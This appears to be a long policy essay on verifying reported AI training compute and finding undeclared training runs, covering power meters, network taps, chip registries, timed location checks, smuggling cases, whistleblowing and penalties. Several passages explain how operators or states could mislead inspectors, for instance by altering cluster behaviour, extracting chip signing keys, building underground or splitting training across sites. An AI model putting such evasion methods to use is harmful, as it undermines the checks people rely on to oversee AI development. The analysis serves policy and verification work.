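Inspectors could also attach their own instruments, so that they would not have to trust anything inside the chip. Large training runs make thousands of chips exchange updates constantly, while chips that answer users' questions can mostly work in small groups. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides an example of the connections between chips, for a model trained with Nvidia GB300s. Within a rack of 72 chips, each chip has a link that carries 1.8 terabytes a second, counting both directions. Between racks, each chip has only 400 gigabits a second, about an eighteenth as much in each direction. A device on the cables between racks could therefore monitor a connection that has fairly limited capacity and that a large training run has to use. It could measure how much data passed without reading it, but that measurement alone would not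 give a reliable estimate of the training compute.

Electricity is easier to measure. V3's 2,048 chips, with their servers and cooling, would draw roughly 3 megawatts, so 57 days of training would use about 4 gigawatt-hours. If the meter showed 8 gigawatt-hours, the run probably lasted longer than declared or the site was also doing other work. A large training run can also make power use rise and fall sharply, because all the chips pause and restart together. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained Llama 3.

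Power meters are ordinary industrial equipment, but identifying a cluster's work from their readings is less certain. In 2022, researchers at MIT published labelled measurements from the university's supercomputer so that others could practise recognising different kinds of AI job, but the people running those jobs had no reason to disguise them. An operator that knows how inspectors will interpret the readings can change what the cluster does to mislead them. The measurements are most useful for ruling out large lies. For example, a site that never drew more than 3 megawatts cannot have run 32,000 H100s.

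### One run, several totals

A developer can pass all of these checks and still report a total that others would dispute, because there is no settled rule on what to count. Abandoned experiments are one source of disagreement. Reinforcement learning is now a larger one, because most of the chips in this stage generate attempts at tasks and only a minority adjust parameters.

Beam's developers used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days of pre-training. They then used about 10,500 for roughly four weeks of reinforcement learning, with about four to five chips generating attempts for each one that was training. If all the chips ran throughout, the totals are:

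| What the developer counts | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 3.2 million |
| Pre-training, plus the chips that adjusted parameters in reinforcement learning | 4.3 to 4.7 million |
| Everything | 10.3 million |

The largest total is more than three times the smallest. The gap would probably be narrower if measured in operations, since chips usually do less arithmetic per hour when they generate text, but it could easily affect whether a run crosses a threshold. The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests using the larger figure, because it includes synthetic data generation along with pre-training and fine-tuning. The FRONTIER Act would count reinforcement learning, but a developer could still argue that only the chips that adjust parameters are doing reinforcement learning.

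Whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 operations may depend on which training stages are counted. It has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 3% below the threshold. DeepSeek then trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, and taught a single final model to imitate them. If those later stages added more than 3%, the full total is above the threshold. A developer could honestly count only pre-training and conclude that it had nothing to notify, or give the same figure knowing that it was incomplete.

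Even the pre-training total depends on how operations are counted. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. If a developer did this for the whole model, the chips would perform about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. V4-Pro's total would then be 1.3 × 10^25 if every operation performed were counted, but still 9.7 × 10^24 by the formula. DeepSeek recalculates only selected results, so its true count would lie between the two. A developer could also report a smaller total by converting operations in other number formats into 8-bit ones, instead of counting every operation as one. DeepSeek does this conversion when it compares how much computation its models need to run, which it gives in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs".

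Under a vague rule, officials who found the lower figure could not prove that the developer had lied. They could avoid most of this problem by asking for the figures behind the total as well as the total itself: the type and number of chips, the hours, the number format and the tokens for each stage, with abandoned runs and generated data listed separately. Officials would then apply their own counting rule. Two developers with identical runs should file identical numbers, and a developer that left out a stage would have to make a specific false statement, which logs, signed records or an employee's account could contradict.

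## Looking for training that nobody declared

Checks on a declared run start from something the developer has provided, such as a total, a log or the model itself. If nobody declared the run, officials have none of these and must look for the chips, the electricity or the people who did the work. Researchers disagree about whether such a search can succeed, and its chances depend largely on the size of the run.

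### Whether training has a signature

Koonin thinks inspectors would have almost nothing to look for. Uranium enrichment needs large and distinctive plants. Biological weapons programmes leave fainter traces, such as orders for unusual DNA sequences or a campaign to vaccinate the attacker's own population. Koonin considers AI training even harder to detect, because a data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that serves advertisements. For example, he says nobody could distinguish training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cloud cluster from running a weather forecast.

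Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They think states could eventually verify compliance in six largely independent ways. But they address a narrower problem, considering only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, and most of their methods assume that inspectors have access to the machines or the staff.

Specifying the size of the runs resolves some of the disagreement. The table uses the standard formula, assumes 40% utilisation, and includes cooling in its rough power figures.

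| Run | Operations | Chips, for two to three months | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^23 | 270 H100s | 0.4 megawatts |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2,000 H100s | 3 megawatts |
| Kimi K3 (outside estimate) | 0.9 to 2.1 × 10^25 | 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells | 4 to 6 megawatts |
| The threshold run | 10^26 | 32,000 H100s | 47 megawatts |

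Koonin is right about the first row, because nobody will find 270 chips from outside, and Baker and colleagues do not claim otherwise. A 47-megawatt site is hard to hide, but a steelworks or an ordinary data centre can draw more power than that, so finding the site would not show what it was for.

Kimi K3 counts as large under Baker and colleagues' definition, but 3,000 chips fill only about 42 72-chip racks, which would fit in one big room. An actor could therefore train one of the world's strongest open-weight models in a space too small to identify by satellite.

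The cloud company in Koonin's own example could also provide evidence of undeclared training. He writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice", but even the smallest run in the table would cost about $1.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. The company would know who had paid, how many chips they had used and for how long.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues call each of their six methods a layer because each could in principle be enough on its own, with the others as backup.

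| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their work, or refuse to work without permission | Needs research |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Needs research |
| Sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Usable now |
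| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | In use now |

The three technical layers work best at sites that officials already know about. A meter in one building cannot reveal a second building.

Finding hidden clusters therefore requires supply-chain controls as well as the technical layers. Inspectors could track chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. Or manufacturers could build chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a signed permission, so a stolen chip would soon become useless. Neither would do much about chips already in use. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Fitting external sensors would be cheaper but could take millions of devices. Using one sensor per rack would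 take far fewer but leave a larger margin of error.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach similar conclusions about timing in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Most of the other methods need years of research. The quickest is probably a secure processor attached to an existing chip, which they think engineers could design and test in less than two years.

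Baker and colleagues point out that a violator needs to defeat only the weakest part of the system. Excellent monitoring at declared sites would give a hostile actor more reason to build an undeclared one. At an undeclared site, the six layers look less independent than they do in theory. Taps and sensors both depend on somebody first tracking the chips, and a small, closely watched workforce would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and informants.

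Interviews require the state's permission, and whistleblower programmes work much better with it. Against a state that refuses all cooperation, national intelligence is the only method ready today. Chip makers and cloud companies in other countries can add to it, because the hostile state does not control them.

### Making cloud companies identify their customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies. They would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and make their foreign resellers do the same. If a company knew that a foreign customer could use the rented computers to train a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks, it would have had 15 days to tell the department.

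The identity checks were based on an executive order from January 2021. The reports about AI training came from the Biden order that President Trump revoked in 2025. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

Such a rule would have covered the case that the department's other proposal missed, in which a foreign developer rents 32,000 chips from an American company for three months. The developer would have had nothing to file, and the government would have learned about the activity from someone else, as it does with wages.

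A cloud company has more reason than an employer to ignore signs of undeclared training, though, because that rental would bring in nearly $140 million. The company also might not know that a job was AI training, since it does not normally inspect what its customers compute. A rule based on the number of chips and the length of the rental would be easier to enforce than one based on the customer's purpose.

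Each provider would see only its own part of the work, so a customer that rented from several might look unremarkable to all of them. Officials would notice only if one office combined the reports. The proposal also covered only American providers and their resellers. A Thai company renting out chips in its own data centre would have had no duty to report, and a state that trains on its own chips has no provider to report it.

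### Counting the chips

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. Owners would report every sale, move and breakdown. Because chips have serial numbers, inspectors could in theory account for every one, whereas they can measure plutonium only approximately.

A small error would still matter because the industry is so large. One estimate puts American production in 2026 at the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, a type of Blackwell chip. Losing track of 1% of them would have these consequences:

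- Chips unaccounted for: 6.89 million × 0.01 = about 69,000
- Runs of Kimi K3's estimated size, at 3,000 chips each: 69,000 ÷ 3,000 = 23

All 23 runs could take place at once, and three months later the same chips could be used for 23 more. If a single actor had all 69,000 chips, it could perform about 4.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, nearly five times the American threshold. Unemployment Labs thought K3 most likely took 2,000 to 3,000 chips but did not rule out as many as 8,000. At 8,000 chips per run, the missing chips would be enough for only eight runs.

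Honest owners could easily cause an error of that size. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, faulty chips interrupted training 148 times in 54 days. If every fault had meant replacing a chip, Meta would have replaced about 6% of them in a year. With each replacement, someone could forget a form or falsely report a sold chip as broken. Inspectors could ask to see the broken chips, but owners would then have to keep them.

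Random checks can detect a shortage cheaply. If 1% of chips are missing from their registered locations, an inspector who asks to see 300 random ones has a 95% chance of finding at least one gone:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95

An inspector would have to check about 6,900 chips to have the same chance of noticing that 3,000 were missing from 6.89 million. That is still manageable, but it works only if the register has no other errors. If careless owners have already misplaced 1% of the chips, the inspector should expect to find about 69 missing, or about 72 if another 3,000 have been diverted to a secret site. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of three, so the inspector could not tell whether any chips had been diverted.

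A registry also misses chips that their makers never registered. Even a fully accurate American registry would not show a Chinese state programme that used Huawei's chips.

### Asking a chip where it is

Some chips could report their own location, which would make a register easier to check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

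greatest possible distance = reply time × 200,000 ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because the signal would need 26 milliseconds to get there and back. A slow connection can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

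The method depends on the key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location, and researchers have already extracted signing keys from server processors using cheap equipment. If a chip stops responding, it may have moved, broken or lost its connection. Confirming that a chip is in Malaysia doesn't show who is using it or what for.

The proposed Chip Security Act would require similar checks on advanced American chips sent abroad. It would accept inspections, company statements or timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These methods vary greatly in strength, and a company's statement about its own chips is only another self-report.

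Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March 2026. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and listed "periodic" inspections as one acceptable method. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objected that owners could move chips before a scheduled inspection.

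The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

Opponents also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out requiring a kill switch. That answers the fear that the US government could turn off a customer's chips, but attackers could still exploit flaws in badly written location software.

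Congress was close to passing the bill in early December 2026. Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated defence text on 8 December. The next day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. Even if it passed, years of earlier exports would remain abroad, and the quoted requirement appears to cover them only if someone moves or resells them.

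### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Estimates of chip smuggling are very rough. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all the chips were H100s, 140,000 of them could carry out four training runs of 10^26 operations at once. With 10,000, one run of that size would take more than nine months.

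Court cases have established much smaller numbers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling after exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. Prosecutors can prove only the cases they find, so this figure is weak evidence of the total.

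A larger case was still open in December 2026. US authorities allege that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, helped divert them to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, but said that Nvidia had not known.

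Huang also could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made on the company, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), an account by the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which questioned him. Nvidia may have records of details that Huang did not remember. Still, a supplier can report only what it knows, and it may lose a sale by asking careful questions. A reporting rule would therefore have to specify which checks suppliers must make.

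A foreign developer can also get computing power without smuggling anything. The main routes differ in law:

| Route for a Chinese developer | Position under US export rules |
|---|---|
| Buying H200s for use in China | Lawful if Washington approves the sale |
| Renting time on chips that a non-Chinese company owns abroad | Generally lawful, with exceptions such as weapons work |
| Buying Blackwell servers for a subsidiary abroad | Prohibited without a licence |
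| Bringing Blackwell chips into China | Prohibited without a licence |

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of breaking these rules. He wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used GB300s (a type of Blackwell chip) in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. Stan (2026), in *White House*, says that Huang disagreed. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary that ChinaTechNews republished, says that days later neither company had publicly addressed the allegations.

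Kratsios's statement combines two claims that the law may treat differently. If Moonshot bought Blackwell servers without a licence, someone broke the export rules, wherever the servers were. A memo from May 2026 had reaffirmed that American companies could not sell Blackwells to Chinese firms. If Moonshot only rented time in Thailand from a company that owned its chips legally, it may have broken no export rule. The traces that DePue later found in K3's weights support the claim that Moonshot used Blackwell chips, but they don't show whether it bought or rented them.

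Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's most powerful model on a large scale, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Counting chips would not reveal distillation, but Anthropic could look for it in its own customer records, so AI companies are another possible source of third-party reports.

Whether a computing cluster was lawfully rented or smuggled matters less to a government looking for undeclared training than to a prosecutor, because a lawful rental in Thailand can produce the same model as a smuggled cluster. The rental may also be easier to discover, since a landlord with a legal business can keep invoices and answer questions without admitting to a crime.

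### Buildings and electricity

Satellites can photograph construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can pick up waste heat. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images, along with permits and company announcements, to estimate the capacity of the world's largest data centres. Their owners are not trying to hide them, so Epoch's success is weak evidence that the same methods would find secret sites.

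Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as a supplement to their six layers of verification, because a state could put a data centre underground or inside a building that seems to have another purpose. Analysts would then need some other reason to suspect the site. Inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear site for years without entering the relevant buildings.

Electricity companies have better information than satellites provide. A new customer that needs 47 megawatts around the clock has to arrange a connection well in advance, often years ahead. An honest utility could report such requests, as a bank reports interest. But a government running a covert programme may own the utility. It could also build its own power station, although it would then have to hide that too.

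A developer might not need one large site. Scher and Thiergart expect better methods for training across several data centres, which would let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips work on the same model. Seven such sites could replace the 32,000-chip cluster, and each would draw about 7 megawatts, roughly as much as a large hospital. This is the main reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, since tracking can reveal that chips are missing no matter where they have been taken.

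Other suppliers, such as those selling the specialised cooling and electrical equipment that data centres need, may also notice signs of undeclared training, and builders know when they are building a data centre. Financial auditors could look for large payments that a company's declared activities don't explain. Each of these leads is weak on its own, but an investigator who already suspects a particular company could use them to decide where to look next.

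### People who know

Large training runs have involved many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google for Gemini. These lists leave out many of the builders, suppliers and maintenance staff.

The chance that someone talks rises quickly with the size of the group. If each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report is:

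- for 287 people: 1 − 0.99^287 = 94%
- for 20 people: 1 − 0.99^20 = 18%

If each person has only a 0.1% chance of revealing a secret AI programme, the chance that at least one of 287 people does so falls to 25%. Nobody knows the true chance per person, and it surely varies with the danger. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet biological programme, yet the first detailed account came from Pasechnik, more than 15 years after it began. Many of them knew only a small part of the programme, and they could not easily leave the country or call a foreign inspector.

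Whistleblower programmes try to raise the chance that any one person will report. Baker and colleagues suggest rewards, anonymity and regular private meetings between employees and inspectors. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would set up a programme for people who report chip smuggling (Fang, 2026, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program*). The programme should work best with traders, freight companies and data-centre staff outside the hostile state, who can speak more safely than that state's own engineers.

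AI may leave fewer potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the staff that a training run needs, although people would still have to build and maintain the site. A programme with 20 trusted engineers and many AI agents would be much harder to detect through witnesses than one with 287 engineers.

Intelligence agencies can recruit informants instead of waiting for volunteers, and they can intercept messages or break into networks. Foreign intelligence helped expose several of the hidden nuclear programmes. But outsiders often cannot check an agency's claims. Kratsios's accusation became more convincing after DePue published evidence that other researchers could test, though an agency that publishes its own evidence may lose the source.

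### Combining imperfect searches

There is no established figure for the chance of finding a hidden AI site. The numbers here are invented to show what happens when officials combine several methods. Say that satellites, chip records and informants each find 30% of hidden sites, and that success with one method has nothing to do with success with another. Each method then misses 70%, and together they find about two-thirds:

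share found = 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 66%

Real methods often fail on the same sites. A state that builds underground is also likely to vet its staff carefully and buy its chips discreetly. If half of all hidden sites are careless and half are careful, each method might find 50% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. Its average is still 30%, but the combined result is lower:

| Type of site | Found by each method | Found by at least one of three |
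|---|---|---|
| Careless | 50% | 87.5% |
| Careful | 10% | 27% |
| Average | 30% | 57% |

The average is also the wrong figure for a government worried about one capable enemy. That enemy probably runs a careful site, so the chance of finding it is 27%, not 57% or 66%. If all three methods missed exactly the same sites, adding the second and third would leave the share found at 30%.

Hiding from one detection method can also make a state easier to catch with another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that hides a data centre from satellites by putting it under water. Few companies have built one, so the state might have to hire a contractor whose employees could talk. Even an underground site would need more builders and more money than an ordinary one. Officials therefore gain most from adding a method that a hostile actor's existing precautions don't defeat. For example,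 a chip register in another country may do more to expose an underground site than a better satellite would.

Officials are also more likely to discover an undeclared project if it needs long preparation before training starts. If they have a 5% chance of discovering it in any given month, they have only a 14% chance of finding it during a three-month run. If the state first spends 21 months buying chips and preparing the site, the chance over the full two years is 71%. A state that already has a suitable data centre can skip most of that preparation, which leaves officials less time to find the project.

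## Responding to a bad report and deciding what the rule is worth

A government that checks developers' declarations will eventually discover that some are late, mistaken, missing or false. These failures need different responses. If an honest mistake is punished as harshly as a lie, a developer that finds an error in its own report may decide it is safer to keep quiet than to correct it.

### Late reports and honest mistakes

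A late report is the easiest failure to prove, since officials only have to compare two dates. Lateness matters because a report that arrives three months late may describe a run that has already finished. A fine that grows every day gives the developer a reason to hurry, but it has to stay below what the developer would expect to lose by never filing. Suppose the fine for a missing report is $10 million and officials discover one missing report in 20. A developer that never files expects to lose $500,000. If it would owe $1 million for filing two months late, it does better not to file at all.

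An honest mistake calls for a question and then a correction, as with the 512 chips in the EngGPT2 report. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would protect developers that find and correct their own filing errors in good faith. It would penalise them for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep required records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. Similarly, pilots in the United States who promptly report their own accidental rule-breaking can usually avoid punishment.

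Protection for developers who correct their own reports needs a time limit. Syria amended its chemical weapons declaration 20 times, often after inspectors had found something, and a dishonest developer could likewise correct each false figure only when officials question it. One option is to protect a correction only if the developer makes it before anyone asks.

Officials can also look at the direction of the errors. If honest mistakes are equally likely to overstate or understate a run's size, the chance that six in a row understate it is 1 in 64. That pattern would justify an inspection, but it wouldn't prove dishonesty, because one bad habit, such as always forgetting the same stage of training, could cause all six errors.

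### Refusals and false statements

A refusal to answer is easier to prove than a hidden run. Officials need only show that they asked the company a lawful question and got no answer by the deadline. To prove a hidden run, they have to find the chips, show that they trained a model above the threshold and connect the work to the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found North Korea in breach after the country refused an inspection, although nobody had found the missing plutonium.

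Officials can enforce a reporting duty against a silent company only if the duty does not depend on the training run the company is hiding. Under California's SB 53, a company owes a report only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Officials who suspect a silent company must first prove that it trained such a model, which is what they wanted to learn from the report. A duty is easier to enforce if it starts with something officials can already see, such as a purchase of 10,000 chips, or with a written question from the government. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal set a 30-day deadline for answering the department's questions, but relied on companies to come forward first.

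The duty also has to be public. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) notes that the Trump administration had not released its framework for sharing models with the government, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Even if that framework became compulsory, officials would struggle to punish a developer for ignoring terms it had never seen.

Senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that a company is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would put more of the work on developers. The proposed power concerns safety, but Congress could write a similar one for training runs, requiring a company with 30,000 chips, for example, to show what it had done with them.

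A false statement is harder to prove than a refusal, because prosecutors must show that it was false and that the speaker knew it. But they don't have to prove that the model was dangerous. A company breaks the law if it knowingly says its chips ran weather forecasts when they were training a language model. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important can bring up to five years in prison, while refusing to answer would have brought at most one year under the 2024 proposal. An executive hiding a training run would therefore have risked less by refusing to answer than by lying.

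That order makes sense for officials, since a refusal shows them where to look and a believable lie may send them somewhere else. But the penalty for refusing can't be trivial, and a $10,000 fine adds less than 0.01% to the cost of a 10^26 run.

Some companies will refuse to hand over records because they fear leaks, not because they are hiding a run. Before imposing a penalty, officials could offer to read the records at the company's offices and take no copies. If the company refuses this offer too, there are fewer innocent explanations for its refusal.

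### *Haynes* and the right to stay silent

An American can sometimes refuse to fill in a government form because the answers would reveal a crime. One of the clearest examples involved the National Firearms Act, under which the government in the 1960s taxed and registered machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled shotguns and other weapons that Congress associated with gangsters. Federal prosecutors in Texas charged Miles Haynes with possessing an unregistered weapon of this kind. He argued that the charge violated the Fifth Amendment, which says the government may not compel people to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case.

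The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with him in *Haynes v. United States* (1968). The Act excused people from registering a gun if they had made, imported or acquired it in line with the Act's other rules, so most of the people who still had to register had obtained their guns illegally and would have confessed by filling in the form. The Court held that a proper claim of the privilege was a full defence to charges of failing to register and of possessing an unregistered gun. The government suggested that the Court save the register by restricting how prosecutors could use it, but the Court declined.

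Congress instead rewrote the law to require makers, importers and sellers to file the paperwork, and to bar prosecutors from using the filings as evidence of earlier offences. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new version in *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about unregistered hand grenades. For guns that changed hands, Congress had in effect replaced a self-report with a third-party report.

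American AI companies cannot use Haynes's defence. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation has no Fifth Amendment privilege. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court said that this holds whatever the company's size, and that people who hold a company's records must hand them over even if the contents incriminate them personally. A lower court has applied the rule to limited liability companies too, according to a Justice Department brief (2019). The rule still stands, though some legal scholars think it is wrong because the amendment protects any "person" and the law treats companies as persons for many other purposes.

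A company that trained a model on smuggled chips must therefore answer a lawful question about its hardware or commit a second offence by refusing. Its executives can invoke the privilege to avoid testifying about their own conduct, but they cannot lie. People who trained a model without forming a company might have a claim like Haynes's if the form required them to admit to a crime. But few individuals could pay for a run of 10^26 operations, and such a run is legal, so reporting it would not normally incriminate anyone.

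European companies have slightly more protection. Since 1989 the EU's highest court has let them refuse to answer competition investigators' questions when answering would mean admitting wrongdoing, but they must still supply facts and documents. The number of chip-hours used in a training run is a fact, so this exception would probably not help a developer much.

### Penalties that reach foreign actors

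A government can fine or prosecute a company whose money and managers are within its reach. It can pressure other companies by closing its market to them or cutting off their supplies.

US government action kept two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Nobody had accused their developer, Anthropic, of filing a false report, but the same power could be used to enforce a reporting rule. A company with $10 billion in annual sales would lose nearly $500 million in sales over 18 days, far more than the $1 million that California can fine it for a violation. Senate negotiators also want a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

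Barring a model from the market works less well when the developer gives the weights away. If Moonshot refused to answer questions about Kimi K3, the United States could stop the company from selling access to Americans and stop American cloud companies from hosting the model, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. These bans would also hurt American companies such as Cursor, which built a product on one of Moonshot's earlier models.

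Restricting supplies hurts any actor that depends on foreign chips or rented computing. The threat of restrictions loses force once a government has carried it out, because a company that can no longer buy American chips has less to lose by refusing to answer the next question. It also has more reason to buy from Huawei, whose sales records American officials can't inspect. If the ban ends when the company answers, the company still has a reason to do so.

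No reporting law gives a government any of these powers over a covert state programme that is not required to report to it. Officials who discover such a programme will have to rely on sanctions, export controls and diplomacy, which they could use without a reporting rule.

### Whether the rule burdens only the compliant

A familiar objection is that, because enforcement is limited, honest companies will do the paperwork, rivals will ignore it, and the country will handicap only itself.

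Koonin gives the most developed version of this argument. He expects democracies to comply visibly with an international AI agreement, while authoritarian states with secretive research programmes treat it as optional. The agreement would then restrain the competitors of the states that caused the most concern. He also doubts that governments can supervise AI laboratories as they do banks. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but a laboratory that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or publish its models.

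Koonin argues against attempts to control AI development worldwide but supports domestic reporting. He would require leading US laboratories to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a designated government body confidential access to those records. He wants officials to admit that this creates accountability only within their own jurisdiction. He also warns that documentation rules can turn into "compliance theater".

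His objection is weaker against reporting than against limits on training. A company that must stop at 10^26 operations falls behind a rival that carries on, but reporting a run need not delay it. Moving abroad to avoid a quarterly form would also make little sense, especially as the FRONTIER Act would cover foreign developers that do business with Americans. Laboratories do depend on something that governments can influence, because most of them need chips designed by a few American companies.

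The objection still applies if reporting becomes a slower process, such as one where officials must approve each report before training can start. A three-month backlog would then extend a three-month run to six months, and foreign rivals would not face that delay.

### What honest reports are good for

Honest reports can help a government deal with hostile actors that file nothing. An actor that cannot train a powerful model may try to steal one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a terabyte, which a thief could copy in about two and a quarter hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. Training that model would have taken 32,000 chips three months. A government that knows which laboratories hold such models, and how they guard them, can warn the laboratories or help them with security.

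Reports can also narrow a search. Suppose officials know of 40 sites with enough chips for a 10^26 run, one of which hosts an undeclared run. They have time to inspect four. If they choose at random, they have a 10% chance of inspecting the right one. If 32 owners file reports that pass basic checks, and the guilty owner is among the eight who don't, inspecting four of those eight sites raises the chance to 50%.

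But if the guilty owner files a convincing false report, officials who inspect only the other eight sites will never find the run. They would do better to use one of their four inspections on a site chosen at random from the 32. This lowers their chance of catching an owner who files no report to 37.5%, but raises their chance of catching a liar from zero to 3%. A false report also gives officials a signed statement to check, and prosecutors can use it if an employee comes forward years later.

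*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, makes a broader case for reporting. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that lawmakers may lock in bad policies if they act too early, and may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but makes them disclose evidence about the risks, which officials can check and later lawmakers can use. The researchers also think California needs more people who can evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. This case would hold even if no hostile actor ever filed a report, because it rests on what officials learn about the companies that do.

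### Reports on AI that builds AI

In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a different kind of disclosure, in which major developers would have to tell federal officials whether, and how extensively, they use their own AI to develop new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). At the time, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was working out the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

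The group's August blueprint gives a detailed version of the same idea, modelled on the reports that listed companies file with America's financial regulator. Developers would report every quarter, and within four business days of any major change. ARI wants the reports to rely on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that AI systems use for autonomous research and the share of their output that a person reviews. Companies' own estimates of how many researchers the AI replaces would only supplement these figures.

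Such reports would show how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI agents, which training compute doesn't measure. Two laboratories could each declare a run of 10^26 operations, although one relies on human researchers and the other has AI agents running thousands of experiments a week. The second may improve much faster, and a thief who stole its model might also gain an automated research staff.

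The August plan would apply only to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI deliberately limits the plan to a handful of wealthy companies. Kimi K3 was probably too small for the plan to cover Moonshot.

### What reporting costs

There are no good public figures for the cost of compliance, but it can be roughly estimated. If a developer employed ten people full-time on reporting, at $300,000 each, it would spend $3 million a year, about 2% of the cost of a single 10^26 run at $2 per chip-hour. Companies that stay below the threshold would pay almost nothing.

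Overlapping rules add work because a developer may have to report the same incident to California, New York and the federal government, each with its own deadline. The Senate draft that Stan describes would override state AI laws. ARI would instead let a company satisfy a state requirement by meeting a federal one that covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. Either could reduce duplication, but overriding state laws could leave officials with less information if the federal rule is weak.

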